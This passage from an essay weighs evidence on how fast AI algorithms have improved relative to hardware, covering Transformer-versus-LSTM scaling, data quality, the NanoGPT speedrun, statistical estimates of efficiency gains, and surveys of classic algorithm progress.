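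The reason the exponents differ is less clear. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, point to self-attention, which a Transformer uses to compare each token with the others. Self-attention adds too much overhead for small models, but it lets chips process all the tokens in a passage at once, whereas an LSTM must process them in order. Parallel processing saves time but does not by itself reduce the number of operations, so it can't be the full explanation.

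The other scale-dependent improvement was a better division of training compute. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger network and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger network. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling.

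Gundlach and colleagues calculated, but did not test experimentally, how much computation the older rule would waste. Their formula gives almost no waste at 10^19 operations, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22, and about 18x at 10^24. The calculation assumes that developers followed the older rule, which is unknown for many models.

At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which they take as the budget of a notable model in 2023, the total gain since the LSTM comes to about 3,360x:

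| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Better division between parameters and text | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6x | 12% |

The two scale-dependent improvements make up 88% of the total. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000x, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisation or many small untested improvements might explain the gap.

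### The comparison with hardware depends on the size of the run

At large training budgets, algorithmic efficiency rose 3,360x over the eleven years to 2023, doubling about every 11 months. Hardware improving at the rate of Moore's law would have gained 45x over the same period.

For training runs of 10^16 operations, however, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress may have been worth only 20x, while Moore's law gives 32x. If so, algorithms improved more slowly than hardware for small training runs, even in the most heavily funded task. The researchers conclude that developers with large budgets have seen far greater algorithmic gains than small developers, while small developers' gains looked more like the gains from hardware.

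That conclusion holds only for very small runs. The measured gains of 7.9x and 29x exclude mixture of experts. Doubling them to include it gives 16x at 10^15 operations and 58x at 3 × 10^16. Algorithms therefore overtake a decade of Moore's law somewhere near 10^16 operations. AlexNet took 27 times that much computation in 2012, and a university group with a modest budget would be well past the crossover. At AlexNet's scale, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is roughly 60x on the fitted curves, already more than eleven years of Moore's law.

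### Why the choice of reference model matters

Scale dependence also makes it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving, because the measured rate depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, each time with more computation. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM appears to rise by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. But the same models, trained with the same amounts of computation, show a constant 2x efficiency gain over an ordinary Transformer, so the growth rate is zero.

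Language-model developers increased their training computation quickly, so a comparison with an old baseline will show rapid algorithmic progress even in years when nobody invented a new algorithm.

The choice of baseline also explains why modest and very large estimates of progress in language models can both be right. A comparison that starts in 2012 includes the invention of the Transformer in 2017, so it shows much larger gains than one that starts in 2019.

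### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest models in these experiments took roughly 10^17 operations to train, so the 3,360x figure comes from extending two fitted curves across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this extrapolation matters by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. The total ranged from 485x to 35,860x when they held the curves in place at 10^16 operations, and from 17x to 2.16 million when they did not.

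The unanchored range is too pessimistic because it also changes losses that had been measured, so the anchored range is a fairer guide. Even the lower end of the anchored range is about ten times the gain from Moore's law, so an error of that size would not change the conclusion that algorithms contributed more than hardware at large scale. The 3,360x figure is accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

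The researchers treat the changes made to the Transformer since 2017 as equally useful at every scale, because the exponents of 0.093 and 0.089 are nearly the same. But between 10^15 and 10^22 operations, that small difference would double the modern version's advantage.

I think the most serious doubt concerns the LSTM, since researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and mostly stopped working on LSTMs.

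Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, and they accept that more tuning might narrow the gap with Transformers. Removing dropout, which the standard 2017 recipe included, cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Part of the Transformer's measured advantage may therefore reflect the research effort it has received since 2017.

Sanderson and colleagues ran into a different difficulty with small experiments. They trained GPT-2-style models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and expected layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention (which speeds up self-attention by moving data through the chip's memory more efficiently) to help equally at both sizes. Together, the three techniques gave a gain of 3.48x in the smaller model but only 1.80x in the larger. If the gain kept halving like that, the techniques would harm large models,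 yet developers of large models use them routinely.

The final losses suggest the opposite, since the three techniques lowered the loss by 0.14 in the smaller model and by 0.26 in the larger. Sanderson and colleagues stopped every run after 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of full training, so the measured gain may depend partly on how far along each model was when training stopped. Unfinished runs at two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend in either direction.

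### Dividing the gain between data and model design

Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of training data themselves, but Patel and Han (2026) did in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe (the network's design, optimiser and training settings) and one public text collection. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered.

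They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 operations, and some at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19. Losses on different texts are not comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 operations, the gains over the six years were:

| Change, 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0x | 20 months |
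| Better model recipes | 3.7x | 38 months |
| Both together | about 15x | 18 months |
| Moore's law, for comparison | 8x | 24 months |

Data improved faster than Moore's law, but model recipes improved well below that pace, at about half the rate of data on a logarithmic scale. So the 2020 claim holds in this experiment only if "algorithms" includes data. Even then, the joint gain of 1.57x a year is barely above the 1.49x annual growth in computation per dollar that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025.

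Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent. If the savings in computation were independent, they would multiply to about 44x (12.0 × 3.7). But the joint gain of 1.57x a year compounds to only 15x over six years, or between 11x and 20x using their error range. If these figures are taken at face value, a developer who already had the 2025 data would gain only another 1.25x from the 2025 recipe.

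Their evidence for independence is that a model in which each recipe and each text collection adds a fixed number of points to the test score explains 88% of the variation across the 49 combinations. This implies that savings in computation multiply only if scores rise linearly with the logarithm of computation, at the same slope for every combination. The 88% also describes the whole grid, with one training run per combination, whereas the joint gain depends on a single corner of it. Both results can be true, but the separate gains should not be multiplied. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined components. The product of the separate gains was almost three times the gain they measured.

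The choice of test probably favours some kinds of data too. The Pile, which includes computer code, patents and medical papers, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because OLMES consists of ordinary English questions, and they expect tests of coding or problem-solving to give very different figures.

They also warn that filtering may matter less in large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. The 3x estimate for data in Gundlach and colleagues' total is consistent with this. It comes from a comparison of text collections at 10^20 to 10^22 operations. Most of the older web collections were within a factor of three of each other, although the makers of the newest collection claimed a 10x gain for it.

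The low figure for model recipes may understate what researchers achieved. Patel and Han argue that much research on model design made larger training runs possible by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An experiment at 10^19 operations does not measure the value of solving problems that appear only at 10^24. The recipes tested were also all public, and the leading companies may have better ones.

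### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun shows in more detail what concentrated effort can achieve on a single target. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting point, in May 2024, was a reproduction of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that took 45 minutes. By June 2026, human contributors had cut this to 79.7 seconds, and an automated research system from the company Recursive had reached 77.5 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*. Training therefore became about 35 times faster in about two years on the same hardware.

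After the rapid early fall, the record was 3 minutes in January 2025, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a plateau that lasted until July. From January 2025 to June 2026, the record speed rose 2.3x, equivalent to a doubling every 14 months. This is close to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found for image classification, although speedrun records measure time in seconds and they counted operations.

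Many of the early gains came from applying ideas that already existed. According to Jordan's project description from September 2024, preserved by Ecosyste.ms, the first changes halved the text needed from 10 billion to 5 billion tokens. They included tripling the learning rate, changing the schedule for lowering it, and adding rotary encoding. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, changes to the model's architecture dominated the early records. Improvements to attention and to the division of work among chips came next, followed by better optimisers and better low-level code for the chips. The later gains therefore include a good deal of engineering that reduces training time without reducing the number of operations.

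A separate track of the contest removes most of that engineering by counting training steps and allowing changes only to the optimiser and a few related settings. Progress there is much slower. The track started at 3,290 steps, and Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives the human record in May 2026 as 2,990. AI agents then lowered the record to 2,930, a gain of 2%, after about 10,000 training runs that used 14,000 hours of chip time. A later ranking by Prime Intellect puts the human record at 2,600 steps, so the total gain on this track is less than 1.3x.

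The main contest has cost little by the standards of AI research. The Decoder reports that METR estimated each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. A 33-fold speedup equals about 350 successive gains of 1%. At METR's rate, these would take 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work for one person, and cost under $1 million. METR considers its estimate very uncertain, and the estimate excludes the cost of inventing the techniques that contributors borrowed.

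Some of the speedrun's improvements have carried over to a larger model. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that training a model to the level of the full-sized GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026. Techniques from the speedrun contributed to this 600-fold fall. If computation per dollar doubled every two years, hardware accounts for a factor of 11, and algorithms, data and fuller use of the chips account for the remaining factor of about 50.

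A similar contest in a much smaller field also made rapid gains, so the speedrun's pace should not be attributed to the wealth of language modelling. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a contest for models that make predictions from tables of data, in which training time fell from 74 minutes to 0.92 minutes, an 81-fold gain, with 22 times fewer training datasets. A contest can produce large gains quickly wherever the starting point is poorly optimised and contributors can borrow techniques from elsewhere.

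### Training scale, data and researcher time

For language models, spending on larger training runs is the strongest candidate explanation for the biggest algorithmic gains. The Transformer dates from 2017, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to several hundredfold as training budgets increased. Larger experiments may also help researchers find such improvements, since one that helps only at scale is easy to dismiss after a small test. Later studies traced the mistaken advice on dividing the training budget partly to the small size of the models it was based on.

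Data matters most in the small models that Patel and Han trained, where improving it helped three times as much as six years of better training recipes. The datasets are public, so a project with little money can use them without paying for their development. But most of the gain came from filtering the same web crawl more carefully, and filtering can't keep producing gains indefinitely.

The evidence that more researcher time helps is weaker. Funding for language models rose enormously between 2019 and 2025, yet public training recipes improved more slowly than Moore's law when tested at a fixed, small scale. The speedrun shows that a few skilled people can still make rapid progress on a neglected target, mostly by applying what others have discovered. If other tasks resemble language modelling, a poorly funded one would gain more from a larger training budget or a better dataset than from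 a large research programme of its own.

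## Statistical estimates from published vision and language models

Retraining models allows controlled comparisons, but only at scales a research group can afford. Researchers can instead use the scores, training computation and release dates that developers have published for their models. If later models reach the same score with less computation, researchers can estimate how fast the computation needed for that score is falling. These studies can include the most expensive models ever trained, but the researchers have no control over how developers trained them.

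The simplest method is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less and less computation, and draw a line through them. In an example from Anson Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. Extending that trend over a year gives an absurd gain of 5^12, or 244 million times. Drawing the line through several models gives a more plausible estimate, but it still depends heavily on which models happen to fall near the chosen level. Several studies have instead fitted a single formula to many models at once.

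### A formula for image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu collected ImageNet results for 124 image classifiers, with at most three from any one paper. They left out later re-implementations of old networks and networks designed by architecture search. The second exclusion should rule out the EfficientNet that sets the end point of Hernandez and Brown's 44x estimate.

Their formula treats accuracy on the first guess as the product of two fractions, one limited by computation and the other by the number of training images:

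accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(computation)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Computation and the number of images are expressed as multiples of what AlexNet used, so their logarithms are zero for AlexNet. Its year terms are also zero. The formula then gives 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to the network's actual accuracy of about 63%.

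The year terms represent algorithmic progress. The dataset doesn't describe the algorithms, so these terms include any improvement in later networks that computation and data don't explain.

Each year adds 0.159 to C, and multiplying computation by x adds 0.154 × ln x. The two are equal when x is 2.8, so a year of better algorithms was worth 2.8 times as much computation, and a doubling took about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to random resamples of the 124 networks to see how much the estimate depended on which networks were in the sample. The average doubling time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. This is a yearly gain of 2.5x, with an interval from 1.4x to 10x.

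Almost all of the gain was in the use of computation. The year term for data, 0.019, is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Nine months is much shorter than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured by retraining, although 16 lies well inside the interval. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest two reasons for the difference: Hernandez and Brown used an easy performance threshold, and they retrained the old networks with modern software libraries, which made the old designs look better than they had been. The second reason is doubtful because both studies mainly count operations, and a faster library mostly performs the same operations in less time.

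The fit is also rather fragile. Several very different sets of coefficients matched the data about equally well, and 2% to 5% of the resamples, depending on the version of the formula, produced a different set from the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu had to add mild assumptions about plausible values to keep the data terms realistic.

### Dividing the credit between algorithms and computation

A doubling time doesn't measure how much of the improvement in accuracy came from algorithms, because that also depends on how much more computation developers used. Dividing the credit between algorithms and computation is difficult because the value of each change depends on whether the other has already happened. Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each change's contribution over every possible order of the changes.

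To illustrate the fitted formula, suppose a developer starts with AlexNet in 2012 and, five years later, trains a network on the same images with 100 times as much computation.

| Algorithms | Computation | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet's | 60.7% |
| 2017 | AlexNet's | 73.2% |
| 2012 | 100 times AlexNet's | 71.2% |
| 2017 | 100 times AlexNet's | 79.5% |

If the algorithms change first, they add 12.5 points and computation adds the remaining 6.3. If computation changes first, it adds 10.5 points and algorithms add 8.3. Averaged over the two orders, algorithms add 10.4 points (55% of the total) and computation adds 8.4 (45%). With data as a third factor, the same method averages over six orders.

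For pairs of real networks, the shares vary a good deal:

| From | To | Algorithms | Computation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | unchanged |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI attributes roughly 45% of the progress to algorithms, 45% to computation and 10% to data. The share for computation includes bigger budgets as well as better chips, so algorithms may have improved considerably faster than chips even though the two shares are equal.

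Algorithms account for a smaller share of progress in the later pairs because the later networks used so much more computation and data. Heavier spending on chips therefore reduces the algorithmic share even if algorithms keep improving at the same pace. The smaller share is not evidence that research slowed down, because the formula assumes the same algorithmic gain every year.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

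Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 400 models tested on three standard text collections, two drawn from Wikipedia and the third Penn Treebank, and had enough information to use 231 of them. Training compute spans eight orders of magnitude.

The formula predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N, the number of tokens D in its training text, and the years t since a starting date:

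loss = A × e^(−at) / N^α + B × e^(−bt) / D^β

The first part of the loss shrinks as the model size N grows, the second shrinks as the amount of training text D grows, and both shrink over time. One year reduces the first part as much as multiplying N by e^(a/α), and the second as much as multiplying D by e^(b/β). Training computation is proportional to N × D, so algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate of a/α + b/β. With the fitted values, this is 0.004/0.068 + 0.036/0.040, or 0.96, which means a gain of 2.6x a year.

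Ho and colleagues used resampling to estimate a median doubling time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), equivalent to a yearly gain of 2.7x (1.8x to 6.4x). The often-repeated figure of 3x a year comes from this estimate.

In the fitted values, nearly all of the gain comes from better use of data, the reverse of the result for images, but this split is unreliable. Neither year term is statistically significant by itself, and when one rises in a resample the other falls, so only their sum is reasonably well determined. The formula also cannot separate better text from better use of the same text, so the 2.7x includes improvements in data quality.

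The choice of formula adds further uncertainty. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Pooling the best ten gave a doubling time of 7.8 months, but the interval widened to 1.5–17.6 months. According to Epoch AI, a later calculation with updated data left the central estimate at about 3x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x.

Differences in the estimated doubling time compound over several years. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their results to a gain of about 22,000x between 2014 and 2023, but they warn that they saw no gain of even 10,000x anywhere in their data. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to break the 22,000x figure down into individual inventions. Over the same nine years, a doubling time of 14.3 months gives a gain of only about 190x, while 4.5 months gives nearly 17 million.

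At a budget of 10^22 operations, Ho and colleagues estimate the Transformer's advantage over other designs at 6.6x, with an interval from 3.2x to 28x. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352x advantage over the LSTM at almost the same budget. The formula used by Ho and colleagues constrains their estimate. It assumes that the Transformer lowers the loss by the same proportion at every size, so it cannot capture the scale-dependent advantage that Gundlach and colleagues found.

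Ho and colleagues attribute 5–40% of the improvement in language models to algorithms and the rest to computation. The algorithmic share is about 41% between an early network from 2012 and an LSTM from 2016, but 5% between a Transformer from 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019. The latter two were a year apart, which left little time for better algorithms, and developers were scaling up quickly. Ho and colleagues consider rising investment in computation the best explanation for the falling share, ahead of a slowdown in invention.

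### Newer estimates

Both of these studies needed a test that stayed useful for a decade, but models reach nearly full marks on most current tests within a year or two. To get around this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a single capability number and each test a difficulty, choosing the values that together best predict the scores. Models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that share tests with both.

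They assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation:

capability = k × ln(computation) + b

Here k is the value of extra computation and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes within the same family, which share a training recipe, gives an estimate of k. Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average of 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

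The result is very sensitive to k, because k appears in an exponent. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and an estimate of 4x a year, while using LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20x. Ho, Denain and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, started from METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks, measured by how long they take people, that a model completes half the time. Within two families, LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, they found that the horizon grew roughly with the 0.454 power of training computation, so ten times the computation made it 2.8 times longer. From 2019 to 2025, horizons grew faster than the increase in computation alone would explain, and they attribute the rest to algorithms:

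algorithmic growth rate = horizon growth rate / 0.454 − computation growth rate

If horizons double every seven months and computation grows 4x a year, for example, this comes to about 3.4x. Their own data give 3.5x. Unlike the 2024 study, this estimate includes some of the gains from post-training, the further training that turns a general text predictor into a useful assistant or problem-solver. But the 0.454 comes from only two model families, and one of them, LLaMA 3.1, gave odd results in the other study.

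The highest estimate is from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher fitted lines to the models of 2023 to 2025 that reached each capability level with the least computation, and got gains of 16x to 60x a year. These are "catch-up" gains because they are gains in reaching a level that somebody has already reached. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the output of a larger one (distillation), but the developer of the most capable model has no larger model to copy. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT's performance with 3% of the training computation.

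| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | formula with year terms | 2.5x | 1.4x–10x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, language, 2024 | formula with year terms | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.4x (95%); 1.5x–64x with updated data |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | k from LLaMA families | 6x | 1x–50x (across families) |
| the same | k from all models | 2.7x | 1.1x–6.5x (95%) |
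| the same | formula with a year term | 20x | 7x–40x (95%) |
| the same | lines at fixed capability | 10x | 2x–400x (range) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | time horizons | 3.5x | 1.9x–37x (95%) |
| MIRI, 2025 | lines at fixed capability | 16x median, 20x as overall guess | 2x–200x (80%) |

The four estimates from Ho, Denain and colleagues range from 2.7x to 20x, even though they all use the same capability scores. Their main analysis excludes distilled models, but including them only lowers the estimate from 6x to 5x. How a study estimates the value of extra computation affects the result far more.

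### Hidden differences between laboratories

A formula with only a year term treats all laboratories as having equally good algorithms at any time. Parker Whitfill objected to this in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), a reply to the 2024 language study. Laboratories decide how much computation to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, so the two are probably correlated. This can make the estimate of algorithmic progress too high or too low.

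Suppose that in any given year, one laboratory uses 100 times as much computation as another and has algorithms ten times as efficient, so its effective compute is 1,000 times larger. A researcher who assumes the two laboratories' algorithms are equally efficient will attribute the whole difference in performance to the 100-fold difference in computation, and will overestimate the effect of each increase in computation by a factor of 1.5. If both laboratories then increase their computation 5x a year and their algorithmic efficiency 3x, the researcher will attribute most of the improvement to computation and estimate an algorithmic gain of only 1.2x a year instead of 3x.

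The opposite can happen if having few chips forces laboratories to develop more efficient algorithms. If the laboratory with 100 times the computation had algorithms only a third as efficient, computation would look less valuable than it is, and the fitted gain would be about 7x a year.

If money buys better algorithms as well as more chips, the richest laboratories should have both, and estimates that ignore this will understate the pace of algorithmic progress. The more strongly investment drives that progress, the larger the understatement will be.

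The newer studies partly avoid this problem by comparing models within one family, where the recipe is nearly constant. Ho, Denain and colleagues also estimated k from all models together, which they expected to overstate the value of computation. This raised k from 0.168 to 0.22 and cut the estimated yearly gain from 6x to 2.7x. Within-family comparisons have weaknesses too. Each LLaMA family has only four models, and Whitfill and colleagues point out that Meta trained all sizes of LLaMA 3 on the same text, so the larger ones had relatively little text for their size. This makes extra computation look less useful than it would be in a well-balanced design, and algorithmic progress look faster.

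Ho accepts the objection, which he calls potentially devastating. In his essay for Epoch AI, he writes that growth could be as much as nine times slower than his 2024 paper estimated. On a logarithmic scale, that would reduce the rate from 3x a year to about 1.1x.

He nevertheless keeps his best guess of about 10x a year (80% interval 2x to 50x), because several different methods all give gains of at least a few times a year. He also cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training computation as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. That comparison suggests a gain of 2x to 5x a year.

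Ho's estimate of 10x a year includes post-training and better data, and he presents it as an informal guess. He also raises a good argument against it. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not very different. The formulas fitted to long periods suggest nearer 3x a year for pre-training, and the direct comparison with GPT-3 is at least as consistent with 3x as with 10x.

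### Comparison with hardware

Central estimates of software progress range from 2.5x to 20x a year, all higher than the yearly hardware gains of 1.41x from Moore's law and 1.49x in computation per dollar.

The intervals around these estimates make it less clear that algorithms improved faster than hardware. For images, the low end is 1.4x a year, or a doubling every 25 months, which is slightly slower than Moore's law. For language, the low end was 1.8x in the original 2024 paper but 1.5x with updated data, which is about the hardware rate. The low end for Whitfill and colleagues is 1.9x, only a little above the hardware rate, and the interval for one of the LLaMA families includes no software progress.

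Most of these intervals cover chance variation in the data but not mistakes in the formula. If Whitfill's correction were as large as Ho thinks possible, software would have improved more slowly than hardware. So software probably improved faster than hardware in these two fields. The evidence is weaker for algorithms alone, since the language estimates include gains from better data.

### What the estimates imply about investment

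The central estimates of algorithmic progress are almost identical for language models and image classifiers, with doubling times of 8.4 months for language and 9 months for images. Language models attracted far more money in the later years of these datasets, so they should have improved faster if the pace of progress depended strongly on investment.

The similarity between the vision and language estimates is limited evidence that algorithms in the two fields improved at similar rates. The uncertainty intervals are wide enough that language algorithms could have improved more than five times as fast as image algorithms, or only a quarter as fast. Both estimates are also averages over about a decade, during which language modelling overtook image classification as the more prominent field, so they hide any change in the pace of progress that followed a change in investment.

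Spillover between the fields would also make the two rates more similar. ViT-e and several other recent networks in the image dataset are Transformers, a design that came from research on translation. If the fields share methods, image classification can keep pace even when the research is funded elsewhere. As in the retraining experiments, neither field was neglected.

A more basic problem is that a year term doesn't measure research effort, since it rises by one every year however much research is done. Research funding, the number of researchers and the computation available for experiments all grew over the same years, and the year term absorbs the effects of all three. If the number of researchers had doubled every two years, its logarithm would have risen by the same amount each year, so a formula based on that logarithm would fit exactly as well as one based on the date. Their predictions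 would diverge only when hiring slowed. Separating effort from time requires a measure of effort and a period or task in which effort departed from its trend. Whitfill and colleagues do include research effort in their forecasting model, but they assume without testing that algorithmic progress depends on the computation available for experiments.

If progress in language models sped up as spending on them rose, that would be indirect evidence that investment matters. Erdil and Besiroglu say their data on images are too sparse to detect changes of pace. For language, Ho and colleagues split their data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and estimated separate rates before and after. Progress was faster after every split, but the difference was large only for 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, and the data from before 2017 are thin. They found no strong evidence of a drastic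 speed-up, but concluded that their test could have missed a moderate one.

The estimates for 2023 to 2025 are mostly higher than those for earlier years, but this is not evidence of acceleration because the later estimates include post-training and use different tests and methods. No study has applied one method to both periods.

The most suggestive result comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues, who found that growth in their capability scores for the leading models sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95. METR's time horizons show a similar change in 2024, from doubling every seven months to doubling every four. Capability depends on computation as well as algorithms, so these scores do not measure efficiency directly. If training computation grew by a steady 5x a year, and k was 0.168, the acceleration would mean that software progress jumped from 1.6x to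 12x a year.

There are good reasons to be cautious about a jump of that size. When Ho, Denain and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and the change in the real data fell just short of the twofold threshold they had set. They think the faster pace probably came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models use more computation for each answer, and a measure of training computation doesn't include it, so some of the apparent gain in efficiency may be a shift of computation from training to use.

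## Comparisons across many computing problems and AI tasks

Evidence on problems that few people work on has to come from outside image classification and language modelling, and classic computer science is one source. Researchers have compared algorithmic progress with hardware progress on more than a hundred problems, from sorting lists to playing chess, including some that only a handful of people worked on. On most of them, algorithms improved more slowly than hardware. That fits the second proposition in the 2020 claim, but low investment is only one of several possible explanations.

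Most of these problems involve no training. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to solve a given problem, which is more like the computation needed to run an AI system than the computation needed to train one.

### A survey of textbook problems

In 2010, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that in many areas better algorithms had brought far larger gains than faster processors. Its evidence came from a single kind of problem, linear programming. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) assembled a much broader sample of problems to test the claim.

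Sherry and Thompson examined the courses at 20 leading computer science departments and picked 11 subfields that most of them taught, including cryptography, robotics and bioinformatics. For each subfield they took one textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57. They listed the problems that these books treated as important and dropped exercises that no research paper had addressed. This left 113 families of algorithms, each containing all the algorithms that solve the same problem. They traced the improvements in each family through more than 1,137 research papers.

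An algorithm counted as an improvement only if it slowed the growth in the number of steps, in the worst case, as the input gets larger. A simple way to sort a list of n items takes about n² steps, for example, while a better one takes about n × log n. With logarithms to base 2, the better method needs about 100 times fewer steps for a thousand items and 50,000 times fewer for a million. Sherry and Thompson turned such ratios into yearly rates:

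yearly improvement = (old steps / new steps)^(1/years) − 1

For hardware they used the measured speed of processors on a standard set of programs between 1978 and 2017. They could calculate rates for 110 of the 113 families:

| Problem size (n) | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

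The median algorithm family improves faster than hardware only when the problem size, n, is at least about a trillion. Just under half of the families barely improved at any size, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. In that 14%, the number of steps the first algorithm took grew exponentially with n, and a later algorithm avoided this growth, a gain that no amount of faster hardware could have matched.

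So hardware improved faster than algorithms for the typical textbook problem. The second proposition predicts this if such problems received little investment, but Sherry and Thompson did not measure investment. They mention "little attention" as one possible reason why nearly half the families did not improve. Other possibilities are that the best known algorithm is already the best possible, or that the problem is still too hard to solve at the sizes they considered.

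These explanations have different implications for funding, as the maximum subarray problem illustrates. The task is to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum, which is useful in genetics. In 1977 Ulf Grenander proposed the problem with a brute-force method that took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within two years he had cut this to n², and Shamos to n × log n. In 1982 Kadane cut it to n. For a list of a million numbers, this was a trillion-fold gain in five years, from the work of a few people. The growth rate can't go any lower, because any method has to read the whole list. Algorithms for this problem therefore improved much faster than hardware with very little investment, and further investment could not have kept them improving.

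The survey also leaves out progress in approximate methods, memory use and splitting work across processors. Sherry and Thompson count a move from one exponential algorithm to a better one as no effective improvement, because large cases remain impractical to solve in the worst case. Yet practical cases are often much easier than the worst one. Some programs for exponentially hard problems have become thousands of times faster on the cases their users care about, so the share of families that "barely improved" probably overstates how many stagnated in practice.

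These estimates could also overstate progress. A new algorithm may need fewer steps for extremely large inputs but have so much fixed overhead that nobody uses it, as with the fastest known methods for multiplying matrices. To check for this, Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the full step counts for 65% of the families and found almost no overall increase in overhead.

The survey includes only problems that interested a textbook author and at least one researcher, so the most neglected problems are missing. It therefore probably overstates how fast algorithms improve when hardly anyone works on them.

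Differences in problem size also complicate these comparisons. A company with a billion records gains a speedup of about 33 million-fold by moving from an n² algorithm to an n log n one, while someone with a thousand records gains 100-fold from the same discovery. Well-funded tasks tend to have more data, so they will show larger algorithmic gains even if nobody spent more on researching them. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grows with scale.

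The survey's history of discoveries suggests that effort alone cannot sustain the pace of algorithmic progress. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families then known and added 23 new ones. Both figures fell in later decades, although computer science as a whole grew. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had reached their limits, that the remaining improvements were harder to find, or that researchers had moved on to approximate methods, possibly because progress on exact ones was slow.

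### Six domains with measured performance

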